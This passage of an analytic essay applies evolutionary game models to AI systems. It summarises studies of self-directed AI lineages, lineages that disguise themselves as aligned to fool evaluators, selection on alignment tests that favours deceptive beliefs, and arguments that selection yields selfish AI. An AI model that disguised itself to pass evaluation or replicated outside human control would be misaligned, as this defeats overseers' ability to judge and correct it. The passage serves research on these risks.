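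If the advantage depends on the strategies' shares, averaging works only when those shares barely change within one cycle. *Replicators in Fine-grained Environment* (2009) and *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment* (2019) define a fast environment by this condition. They split each payoff into a constant average and an oscillation around it, and each share into a slow movement and a small, fast wobble. Averaging over the wobble gives another replicator equation, which describes the slow movement and contains the average payoffs.

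### When average payoffs mislead

*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (2016) studies a game in which players contribute to a shared pool. When the rate of return on contributions oscillates quickly, the population behaves roughly as it would at the average rate. Another parameter, ω, measures how much each extra contribution adds compared with the one before. Even when ω oscillates quickly, the population does not behave as it would at the average ω, because averaging ω is not the same as averaging the payoffs.

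A likely reason is that payoffs are not proportional to ω. Three contributions are worth 1 + ω + ω², which is 1.75 when ω is 0.5 and 7 when ω is 2. These payoffs average about 4.4, but the contributions are worth only 3 when ω is 1, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2.

Even correctly averaged payoffs can mislead if the population reproduces in rounds and payoffs vary a lot between rounds. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) finds that a prisoner's dilemma with fluctuating payoffs can behave like a hawk-dove game with constant ones. We can build an example by letting each payoff be the number of copies a player leaves per round:

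| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1.1 | 1 |
| Defects | 1.2 | 0.5 and 1.6 in alternate rounds |

Copies multiply from round to round, so a strategy's growth depends on the product of its payoffs, not their average. In a population of defectors, each defector leaves 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 copies over two rounds, while a rare cooperator leaves 1. Cooperators therefore spread, even though two defectors earn 1.05 each on average and defecting has the higher average payoff against either opponent. When defectors are rare, they leave 1.2 copies to a cooperator's 1.1, so defectors spread. The population ends up cycling between about 55% and 62% defectors.

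The defectors in this cycle earn an average of about 1.09 per round and the cooperators about 1.04, yet neither strategy's share of the population grows over a full cycle. The 2018 paper calls such dynamics "unfair". Someone who measured average payoffs would wrongly predict that defectors would soon take over.

Switching between games can also change the chance that a strategy takes over. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) calculates this chance for cooperators when the population alternates between two games, including cases where the games' durations are known only as probabilities. Cooperators do better than in a fixed game. If the second game favors cooperators more than the first, averaging the two games would by itself tend to produce this improvement.

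### Seasons in a finite population

In some species, the payoffs in the mating game vary over the year. Carolina anole lizards, for example, change with the season how males court and how females choose a mate. *Seasonal Floquet states in a game-driven evolutionary dynamics* (Tkachenko, Thingna and colleagues, 2018) models this with a population of males and a population of females, each with two strategies. Each round replaces one male and one female, and the payoffs repeat every 2,000 rounds. With 200 animals of each sex, one cycle lasts ten generations.

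With fixed payoffs, this is the matching game that Denisov and colleagues studied. Its quasi-stationary distribution is centred on the equilibrium, where each sex is evenly split.

In the infinite-population equations, seasonal payoffs add only a small cycle around that equilibrium. In the finite populations, however, the distribution has two peaks far from the equilibrium, where one strategy in a population is close to dying out. The populations cycle along the edge of the range and take two years, not one, to return to where they started. The two peaks balance each other, so the average over many populations still follows the small cycle, although hardly any population is near it.

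Seasonal payoffs had little effect on how long both strategies survived, but they brought the populations much closer to losing one of them. This concentration near the edge became stronger when Tkachenko and colleagues made the populations larger than 200, so the simple prediction doesn't become more accurate when chance has less effect. They chose a year length at which the contrast is sharp, so it may be weaker at other lengths.

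### The delay after an equilibrium disappears

A change in payoffs can also remove the equilibrium that a population is at. If the change was barely large enough to remove it, the population may stay nearby for a long time before leaving.

This usually happens when a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both vanish. Close to that point, suitable units turn the equation of motion into

dx/dt = μ + x²

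If μ is negative, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −√(−μ) and an unstable one at x = +√(−μ). If μ is positive, there is none, and x always increases. But at x = 0, where the two equilibria met, it increases only at speed μ. The time needed to pass through the whole region is

T = ∫ dx/(μ + x²) = π/√μ

with the integral running from minus infinity to infinity. This gives 31 time units for μ = 0.01 and 314 for μ = 0.0001, so a system a hundred times closer to the threshold takes ten times as long. A system that starts exactly at x = 0 needs half the time.

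In Kreindler and Young's model, the threshold above which nothing blocks adoption of a new convention is a payoff gain of 74%, given an initial error rate of 5%. Integrating their equation shows that at a gain of 75%, the convention still takes about 80 generations to reach half the population, with adoption near 14% for most of that time. At a gain of 80%, it takes about 30 generations. Just past the threshold, a small improvement in the new convention can therefore shorten the wait by more than half.

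*Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) shows the same delay in a model of oxygen-producing ocean plankton. Lowering the rate of oxygen production far enough removes the equilibrium at which plankton and oxygen persist. When the rate is just below the threshold, the oxygen concentration stays within 10% of its old equilibrium value from about time 30 to time 300, and then collapses. Nothing in the model changes just before the collapse, so an observer who looked for its cause in recent conditions would not find it.

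Shallow lakes in the Netherlands are a real example. A drop in the water level let plants spread and made the water clear. After the water rose again, some of the roughly 70 lakes that researchers followed became turbid immediately, while others stayed clear for more than four years, although the clear state was no longer stable. In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018) call this a ghost attractor, meaning the influence of an equilibrium that no longer exists. They put the delay at one to five plant generations, so a delay of several years can span only a few generations.

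Ghost attractors are one of five causes of long transients that they identify. Their own examples come from ecology, but games from the earlier sections fit each cause:

| Cause | What delays the change | A comparable game |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost attractor | The system is near an equilibrium that has just vanished | A new convention just past the adoption threshold |
| Crawl-by | The system passes close to an unstable equilibrium | The lengthening stays in rock-paper-scissors |
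| Slow and fast parts | One part settles quickly while another keeps changing slowly | The ultimatum game with rare mistakes |
| Many dimensions | Many components, locations or time delays interact | Large random games that change irregularly before coming to rest |
| Noise | Random shocks prolong fluctuations that would otherwise fade | Two finite populations circling an equilibrium |

The stag hunt after the 25-generation shortage is another crawl-by, in which the population changes slowly because it is near an unstable equilibrium. Morozov and colleagues show that the time spent near such an equilibrium is inversely proportional to the rate at which small deviations from it grow. In the stag hunt that rate is 0.012 per generation, so a deviation takes about 83 generations to grow by a factor of 2.7.

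Hastings and colleagues leave out systems whose conditions keep changing. Their classification therefore helps explain how long a population takes to respond to a change in payoffs, but not how it behaves if the payoffs change again before it has responded.

### Players who look ahead

Changing payoffs can also make a population settle faster. *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) studies a coordination game whose payoffs follow a random walk, taking a small random step up or down in each short period. The players are fully rational, but each can change her action only at random moments, a limit the paper calls a friction.

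Suppose the value of a hare in the stag hunt, H, changes over time, while a successful stag hunter still earns 5. If H is above 5, hunting hare is better whatever the others do. If H is below zero, perhaps because of a fine for catching hares, hunting stag is always better. If H is fixed anywhere between 0 and 5, both conventions are equilibria.

A hunter who has to choose when H is just above zero knows that H may soon fall below zero, and that anyone who chooses then will hunt stag. She will still be committed to her own choice when that happens, so she should hunt stag too. A hunter who faces a slightly higher H can foresee this and should also hunt stag, and so on for higher values of H. The same reasoning, starting at H = 5 and working down, favours hare.

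The two chains meet where a hunter is indifferent. Let X be the share of the population that hunts stag when she chooses. Half of the people she expects to meet before she can switch again made their choice before she did, and a share X of them hunt stag. The other half will choose after her. Once the population starts to tip towards stag, only hare hunters switch, so it moves at a speed proportional to 1 − X. If it tips towards hare, its speed is proportional to X. Burdzy and colleagues prove that the probability of tipping each way is proportional to these speeds, so later choosers hunt stag with probability 1 − X. The overall chance that someone she meets hunts stag is

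½X + ½(1 − X) = ½

The effects of the current convention cancel out, so she chooses as if her opponent were equally likely to do either. Hunting stag is risk dominant, and therefore her better choice, whenever H is below 2.5.

When H drops from 3 to 2.4, everyone therefore switches from hare to stag at their first opportunity. If opportunities come once per generation on average, 99% of the population hunts stag after about 4.6 generations, regardless of population size. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 100 hare hunters would need 49 simultaneous mistakes to make the same switch.

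The cancellation requires players to give equal weight to people who chose before them and people who will choose after them. They do so if they can switch often enough or are patient. Impatient players who can switch only occasionally give more weight to the earlier choosers, because they meet them sooner. Let k be the rate at which players can switch and r the rate at which they discount future payoffs. If payoffs change slowly, a player then acts as if others hunt stag with probability

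(k + rX) / (2k + r)

When r = k, this is 1/3 if everyone hunts hare and 2/3 if everyone hunts stag. Hare hunters then switch to stag only if H falls below 1.67, and stag hunters switch to hare only if H rises above 3.33. Between those values, the population keeps whichever convention it has. As r grows, this range widens towards 0 to 5, which is the range when players respond only to what others are doing now.

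The speed also depends on how payoffs change and how players choose. Payoffs have to change often compared with how often players switch, so that two players who meet have almost always chosen under different payoffs. Only a small part of the population can switch at once, because a large group choosing the same action together could make that action worth choosing. Players also have to see the current payoffs and mix of actions, and most of them need similar tastes.

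The result also holds if payoffs have a seasonal trend or tend to return to an average, instead of following a simple random walk. But each action must be the best choice at some values that the payoffs can reach, even if only in the distant future, because the reasoning starts from those values. If only low values of H were possible, for example, Burdzy and colleagues' argument could still work upward from them to show that players hunt stag wherever doing so is risk-dominant, but it would no longer determine what happens above 2.5.

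The assumption about reasoning is the most demanding. The chain of reasoning from H = 0 to H = 2.5 has many small steps, and each hunter has to trust that the others will follow all of them. People who copy whoever is doing well don't reason this way, so the waits from the earlier sections still apply to them. A firm choosing a technical standard, one of the cases Burdzy and colleagues have in mind, has more reason to consider what others will choose next year.

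## Simulated selection among AI systems: the number of generations needed

The replicator equation and related models also apply to AI systems, provided that more successful systems are copied more. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use such a model to ask whether selection would favour AI that helps people and to work out how long selection would take.

An AI instance in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a policy form a lineage, such as a family of models. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to humans (aligned behaviour), which uses up a fraction c of the resources it could have put into replication, or puts all of those resources into replication (self-directed behaviour). These labels describe an instance's behaviour, not its goals. A lineage's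 aligned share, f, is the proportion of its instances that behave in the aligned way, and each generation inherits it from the last.

In a normal generation, aligned behaviour only slows a lineage down. But all the instances of a lineage may depend on the same weights, hardware and power supply, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. Such a shock happens with probability p per generation. Aligned behaviour can still spread because the instances then need someone to restore them, and humans may prefer to restore the ones that have helped.

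### Why a mixture grows fastest

Suppose first that humans restore every aligned instance and no self-directed one, and that a lineage can't restore itself. Let h be the number of successors that a restored instance leaves after a shock, and m the number that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. A shock then multiplies the size of the lineage by fh, and a normal generation multiplies it by m(1 − cf). Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of these factors:

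g(f) = p·ln(fh) + (1 − p)·ln(m(1 − cf))

A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal generations, but the first shock wipes it out. Setting the derivative of g to zero gives the growth-optimal aligned share:

f* = p/c

With a 5% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping, the fastest-growing lineage is aligned half the time. If the chance of a shock is larger than the cost of helping, full alignment is optimal.

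Mistakes by humans and self-reliance by AI both lower this share. Suppose humans restore an aligned instance with probability q and a self-directed one with probability 1 − q, and a lineage can restore itself k times as well as humans can restore it. Then, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1,

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + k)/(2q − 1)

In the example, the optimal share falls from 50% to 45% if q is 95%, and to 24% if k is also 0.2. The result also assumes that the instances of a lineage choose independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, a mixture no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

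### The time to overtake a rival

Consider a lineage with the optimal share of 50% and a rival that is aligned 25% of the time, with perfect human targeting. After a shock, twice as large a fraction of the first lineage survives, so the logarithm of its size relative to the rival rises by 0.693. In a normal generation it leaves 2.6% fewer successors than the rival, and the logarithm falls by 0.026. The average change per generation is

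0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.026 ≈ 0.01

This average, Δ, is the growth advantage. If the better lineage starts at a fraction z0 of its rival's size, the logarithm has to rise by ln(1/z0) before the two are equal. A theorem known as Wald's identity says that the average total rise at the moment of overtaking is Δ times the average number of generations it took. That rise is at least ln(1/z0), and it can be more because the last step may overshoot. Lo and Zhao therefore get

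average overtaking time ≥ ln(1/z0)/Δ

For z0 = 0.01 and Δ = 0.01, the lower bound on the average time is about 460 generations. This bound is the log-odds formula with shocks added. In our example, the last step can overshoot by at most 0.693 in log-odds, so the average time is between about 460 and 530 generations.

Single histories vary widely around that average. In 460 generations there are 23 shocks on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, and each extra shock offsets about 28 normal generations of losses. The paper shows this with six lineages of equal starting size over 200 generations, using the same values of p and c. The more aligned lineages gain temporarily during runs of shocks and lose ground to the less aligned ones in quiet periods. After 200 generations, the expected lead of the 50% lineage over the 25% one is only about equal to its standard deviation.

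Overtaking a rival close to the optimum takes far longer, because the growth rate barely changes there. Against a lineage that is aligned 45% of the time, the advantage is only 0.00028, and the bound rises to about 16,000 generations.

A generation here is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao estimate takes three months to a year. They count 25 to 120 AI generations in one human generation. 460 AI generations would therefore take 115 to 460 years.

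### What remains after human control ends

As long as humans decide which systems to deploy, they can impose a stronger kind of selection. Lo and Zhao simulate what happens when this control stops. They start with 101 lineages of equal size, with aligned shares from 0 to 100%. For 40 generations, humans cut the successors of self-directed actions by 30% and reward helpful behaviour in normal times. After that, humans drop both measures and do nothing except restore instances after shocks.

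The simulation covers three combinations of shock probability, cost and targeting accuracy, with 500 random sequences of shocks for each. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the mean aligned share over the first human generation after control is at least 0.87 in all three cases. The long-run aligned shares are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. Depending on the case, the share takes a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come within 0.05 of its long-run value.

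Alignment measured in the first 50 generations would therefore mostly reflect the period of control. Using it to predict the long run would be a serious mistake in the case where the long-run aligned share is 0.20, because the simulated human population eventually declines if that share stays below one third. Using the long-run value to predict what the AI systems would do over the next few decades would be just as misleading.

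The speeds differ because selection strength differs. If helping lowers fitness by 10%, the reward raises it by 10% and humans target perfectly, a fully aligned lineage under control leaves 1/0.7, or about 1.43, successors for each one that a self-directed lineage leaves. The natural logarithm of their relative size rises by 0.36 per generation, so 40 generations are enough to make aligned lineages dominant. The advantages that later pull the population back are often a hundredth or less.

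Erosion is faster if humans restore instances without regard to how they behaved. Alignment then brings no benefit, and a fully aligned lineage falls behind by the full growth penalty of alignment in every normal generation. In Lo and Zhao's example, with a 5% penalty and rare shocks, the lineage's size relative to a fully self-directed one falls to 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, of its starting value in 50 generations.

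That figure is a ratio between two lineages, so the effect on the population depends on their starting shares. If the lineages start out equal, the aligned one has 7% of the total after 50 generations. If it starts with 99%, it has 88% after 50 generations and loses its majority after about 90. So even in the fast case, if control has made alignment nearly universal, most systems remain aligned for dozens of generations.

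### Looking aligned

Control may also fail to separate lineages that help from lineages that look as if they do. Another part of Lo and Zhao's paper compares compliant lineages, which pay 10% to be aligned, with lineages that stay self-directed and pay 15% to pass as aligned. There are no shocks, and human evaluators misjudge 10% of the instances that don't pay to disguise themselves. The growth factors in the paper, combined with the log-odds formula, give these times for the faster-growing lineage to go from 1% to 99% against one rival:

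| Penalty for apparent self-direction | Contest | Winner | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Compliant against openly self-directed | Compliant | 51 |
| 30% | Compliant against disguised | Compliant | 344 |
| 90% | Compliant against openly self-directed | Compliant | 6 |
| 90% | Compliant against disguised | Disguised | 247 |

The heavier penalty helps disguised lineages because evaluators sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake. Under either penalty, selection removes openly self-directed lineages long before it determines whether compliant or disguised lineages prevail. With the 30% penalty, 40 generations of control would increase the ratio of compliant to disguised lineages by a factor of only about 2.9. The mix that developers start with would then matter more than which of the two has the advantage.

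### Where the model assumes that selection is instant

Much of Lo and Zhao's analysis concerns how the growth-optimal share changes. It falls if AI systems learn to restore themselves, if a growing number of instances must share limited human help, or if people stop evaluating AI because everyone else enjoys the benefits anyway. In most of these results, the AI population moves to the new optimum at once. Lo and Zhao call this a time-scale approximation and acknowledge that real adjustment could take many human generations.

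The approximation matters most when both populations are changing. In one simulation, a larger human population can restore more AI instances, which makes alignment more advantageous, while a growing AI population does more harm if too few of its instances are aligned. Whether humans survive depends on which process is faster. The aligned share reached the level needed for human growth within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 shock sequences. In the simulations of life after control, however, selection took 12 to 45 human generations to bring the population near its optimum. The parameters differ, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the 52% may be a poor estimate for a population that has to evolve towards each new optimum.

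When lineages can invest in their own recovery, the theory predicts that selection will suddenly switch to favouring lineages that don't help at all, once a unit of investment gives more protection than a unit of helpfulness. The paper compares this prediction with simulated populations that had 100,000 generations to evolve, which would take 50,000 years at two training cycles a year.

All these parameters are illustrative. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures for estimating the shock probability, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. For AI that depends entirely on humans for restoration and gets no rewards in normal times, they also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered plausible. The optimal share was high enough for human survival in 2.4% of these combinations. When they widened or shifted the ranges,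 this figure varied from a few percent to nearly 100%. The way the overtaking time scales with the growth advantage seems more robust, since it doesn't depend on the particular ranges.

### Selecting models by their test scores

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates a more familiar kind of selection, in which developers build on the models that score best on alignment tests. Each model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on the test and one for how much good it does in the world. Beliefs that look good but do harm count as deceptive.

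In each generation, every model takes a test whose questions activate some of its beliefs, and models with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child copies its parent's beliefs, with a few random replacements in some versions. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test score. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting.

If the two numbers are uncorrelated, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection raises this to about 35%, because it removes beliefs that look bad and keeps those that look good, whether or not they do harm. If the correlation is perfect, no deceptive beliefs exist. Selection strength had little effect on the final proportion of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range Eicher tried, but populations settled almost at once under strong selection and took longer under weak selection.

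Without mutation, selection can only act on the sets of beliefs present at the start, and it stops when one of them has taken over, so settling quickly doesn't show that it has found the best possible models. Adding random replacements raised the final test score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. The average true value was slightly negative, and a little lower under strong selection than under weak.

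In another version, beliefs come from three clusters: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Eicher finds this rise troubling, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the neutral cluster is centred just above zero on both scales and so also contains beliefs that look good and do harm.

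Eicher then tried several ways to improve the tests. Evaluators who gradually got better at detecting true value reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the proportion of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher compared this combination only with the baseline, so the results don't show whether all three parts are necessary.

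The paper's main text describes speed in words and does not give the number of generations. Its results therefore support the claim that selection on an imperfect test can favour deceptive beliefs, but they do not show how soon this would happen to real models.

### Four rounds of selection among language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put real language models into seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of the players were simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The others were agents that got each move from a model made by Google, OpenAI or, in the last tournament, Anthropic. Six tournaments had two copies each of 12 strategies, and the seventh had four copies each of five.

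Every tournament had five phases, so there were only four rounds of selection. Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, and rounded the result. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a match ends after any given move.

| Tournament | Strategies left at the end | Largest gain in copies | Agents replaced in the last round |
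|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models, 10% | 8 of 12 | Win-stay, lose-shift, 2 to 6 | 2 |
| Basic models, 25% | 12 of 12 | Tit-for-tat, 2 to 3 | 0 |
| Advanced models, 10% | 10 of 12 | Bayesian program, 2 to 7 | 1 |
| Advanced models, 25% | 12 of 12 | None | 0 |
| Advanced models, 75% | 2 of 12 | Gemini, 2 to 16 | 1 |
| Advanced models, 10%, random player added each phase | 9 of 12 | Bayesian program and generous tit-for-tat, 2 to 4 | 0 |
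| Three language models, 10% | 4 of 5 | Bayesian program and Gemini, 4 to 6 | 0 |

The Bayesian program estimates its opponent's strategy and plays the best response. In the advanced 10% tournament, it gained at least one copy in every round, so the population had not settled when the tournament ended.

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the lack of change at 25% as a stable balance between strategies, but rounding could also explain it. A strategy with two copies needs a score about 12% above average to gain a third copy. At 10% above average, the rule gives it 2.42 copies, which rounds to 2 every time. Without rounding, that advantage would more than double its numbers in four rounds. Even the player that moves at random kept both of its copies in the advanced 25% tournament.

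The 75% tournament shows how fast strong selection can be. The agents based on Google's Gemini grew from 2 of 24 players to 17 in three rounds. Their log-odds rose by about 1.1 per round, roughly a hundred times the growth advantage in the 460-generation example. By then, the only other surviving strategy was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Two such players defect against each other throughout, as do two players who always defect, so there was almost no difference left for selection to act on.

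Selection in these tournaments changed only each agent's share of the population. The models had no memory beyond the current match, and every copy of an agent used the same model and instructions in every phase. The largest change in behaviour came from the prompt, not from selection. The prompt told the agents how likely the match was to end, and the advanced Gemini model cooperated in 85% of its moves when this chance was 10%, but in only 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's model cooperated in 88% and 96% of its moves under the same two conditions, and died out in the 75% tournament. A forecast based only on how the shares evolve would miss this kind of immediate response.

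Each tournament ran once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### Running until one attitude wins

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) followed the design of an earlier benchmark by Willis and colleagues. Before selection began, four models wrote strategies for the prisoner's dilemma: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles, then turned them into computer programs. A population of 12 agents, each with one of these attitudes, then followed a Moran process until only one attitude was left. For each match, agents drew a random program of their own attitude. The study ran each condition 500 times.

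In populations that started with four agents of each attitude and played without errors, cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the direct prompt, strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to an aggressive population in 2% of runs, a cooperative one in 49% and a neutral one in 49%. The corresponding figures for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were 4%, 49% and 47% in the earlier benchmark.

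The split between cooperative and neutral is mostly due to chance. Claude's cooperative and neutral programs cooperate with each other almost all the time, so once the aggressive agents are gone, selection barely favours either side. With six agents of each kind and no selection, the Moran process takes about eight generations on average to eliminate one kind. With 1,000 agents in total, split evenly, it would take nearly 700. A population of 12 reaches a single attitude quickly because it is small, and a large population with the same strategies would probably stay mixed for much longer.

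The starting mix and the error rate also affected the outcome. When eight of the 12 agents started aggressive and 10% of moves were reversed by accident, the aggressive attitude took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues found that newer models led to worse outcomes in a simulation with hundreds of agents and a different rule for how strategies spread. Results from 12 agents may not carry over to populations of that size.

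As in the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, selection changed only how many agents had each attitude. The programs themselves stayed fixed.

### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

The strategies do change in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Two language-model agents each write a program to play a game for them, and each program can read the other's code. Both agents then see the results and write new programs. This continues for ten rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing, using the model Kimi K2. They used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

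Each agent had one of three instructions throughout: to earn as much as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. Agents with the third instruction tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. This may be partly because the agents told to avoid deception wrote many countermeasures into their programs.

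In these ten rounds, the agents read their opponent's code and design a response, as developers might when planning a model's successor. No agent leaves more copies than another, so the rounds involve no selection. A single rewrite can introduce a strategy that no agent has played before, so the log-odds formula sets no minimum time for behaviour to change.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also report that selection in a population that starts with all three kinds of agent leads to approximate program equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain much by replacing its program while the others keep theirs. The agents write these programs while following fixed instructions, so the result doesn't show that the instructions would change.

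## Successive AI models: what a handful of generations can show about values

Researchers can simulate thousands of generations of AI systems in an afternoon, but real models succeed each other every few months or years. Several authors have still used competition to predict what values AI systems will eventually have. Their predictions contradict each other, and none includes a date.

### Selfish machines or helpful ones

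The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection will favour selfish AI. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his reasoning before criticising it. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants do better than others. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or is repaid. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people.

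He expects this to happen fast because AI generations could be far shorter than biological ones. But the argument, as Boudry and Friederich present it, includes no estimate of how much better a selfish system does per generation, and without one we can't calculate how many generations the change would take.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar endpoint with an economic model. Each machine in the model is a unit of hardware whose software divides the machine's output between copies of the machine and goods for people. In the efficient equilibrium, each machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself and then produces goods. Suppose a software error creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy.

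If buyers can read the software perfectly, faulty machines can sell for nothing. Firms that own them then have no reason to pay for the electricity to make extra copies, so the faulty machines don't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine gets the same electricity and the faulty ones multiply. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is also unstable if buyers see an accurate but imperfect signal of how many copies a machine made. As the fault gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in making copies. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

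The instability proof needs only a growth factor above 1, so it applies whether the factor is 1.5 or 1.0001. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all and each faulty machine makes 1.01 copies, faulty machines take about 460 generations to grow from 0.01% to 1% of all machines. At 1.001 copies, they take about 4,600. Better monitoring can't stabilise the efficient equilibrium in this model, but it could greatly delay the collapse, because the large faults that spread quickly are the easiest to detect.

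The opposite prediction is that competition favours AI that serves people well. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to take over, generation after generation. He doesn't say how many generations this would take, but with a slight edge it would be many. Boudry and Friederich add that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. Customers, regulators and liability law rewarded safety in those industries, and the improvement in nuclear power took decades.

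### Breeding rather than natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three minimal conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the typical Darwinian case, variation comes from small, undirected changes, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. AI engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from competitors, and people decide which systems to develop further.

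Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference the most important, and they compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Likewise, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Domestication does not guarantee safety, though. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

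One objection is that an intelligent system could work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection doesn't explain how selection made it that way. For selection to build up selfishness gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates schemers, but it is weaker against the claim that selection favors traits that merely look good. The beliefs in Eicher's simulations had no intentions, yet selection on an imperfect test increased the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm.

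Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They would expect selfish and dominant AI systems to emerge if the systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for many generations. But they doubt that losing control of AI would likely lead to this scenario, since very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

A trait can also spread through the whole industry in one round if every developer adopts a rival's training method, even if the rival gains no customers. The log-odds formula leaves out this kind of spread because it assumes a trait becomes more common only when its carriers leave more successors.

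### Counting the rounds

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If each move to a new major version counts as a round, that is two rounds in three and a half years. Rounds are shorter if smaller releases also count. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5.5 in September, with versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between, which makes four rounds in less than eight months.

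The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Models that have held the top score include GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The lead passed to a new model at least three times in those three and a half years. If one cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year, as Lo and Zhao estimate, there would have been between 3 and 14 rounds over the same period. Even if Anthropic's 2026 pace had held throughout, there would have been only about 21.

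Two other processes run much faster, but neither fits an argument about competition between models. One is training, in which a model's parameters change in a very large number of small steps that can alter its behaviour a great deal before anyone outside the company uses it. But the direction of those steps is set by the developer's training objective, not by customers choosing between rival products, so someone who predicts values from market competition can't count training steps as rounds of that competition.

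Deployed copies are even more numerous, but copies of the same model share the same parameters, so selection has almost no inherited differences among them to act on. Running a million copies instead of a thousand makes the model more common without adding a generation. Customers can also switch models on any day, which changes the models' shares, but they can choose only among the models on offer.

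Releases are therefore the most suitable unit of time for claims about competition, although they probably overstate how much selection takes place, because a developer often replaces its own previous model whether or not that model was losing to a rival. Releases would no longer be the right unit if AI systems started copying themselves without human approval. Hundreds of generations might then pass in a short time, and Boudry and Friederich's exception would apply.

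### The advantage a trait would need

Suppose that models with some trait leave r times as many successors per round as models without it. The odds of the trait then grow by a factor of r each round. Going from 1% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801, so doing it in n rounds requires

r = 9,801^(1/n)

Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by only 9. The table gives the advantage needed in each case.

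| Rounds available | From 1% to 99% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99-fold | 3-fold |
| 5 | 6.3-fold | 1.55-fold |
| 10 | 2.5-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 50 | 1.20-fold | 1.04-fold |

A 5% advantage, which the earlier sections often used, would raise a trait's frequency from 50% to 56% in five rounds, or from 1% to 1.3%. Few surveys of AI behaviour could detect either change.

Much larger advantages are possible. While humans were in control in Lo and Zhao's simulations, a fully aligned lineage could leave 1.43 successors for every one left by a self-directed lineage. At that rate, the aligned lineage's share would grow from 50% to 90% in about six rounds, and from 1% to 99% in about 26. Gemini's odds roughly tripled every round in the prisoner's dilemma tournament it came to dominate.

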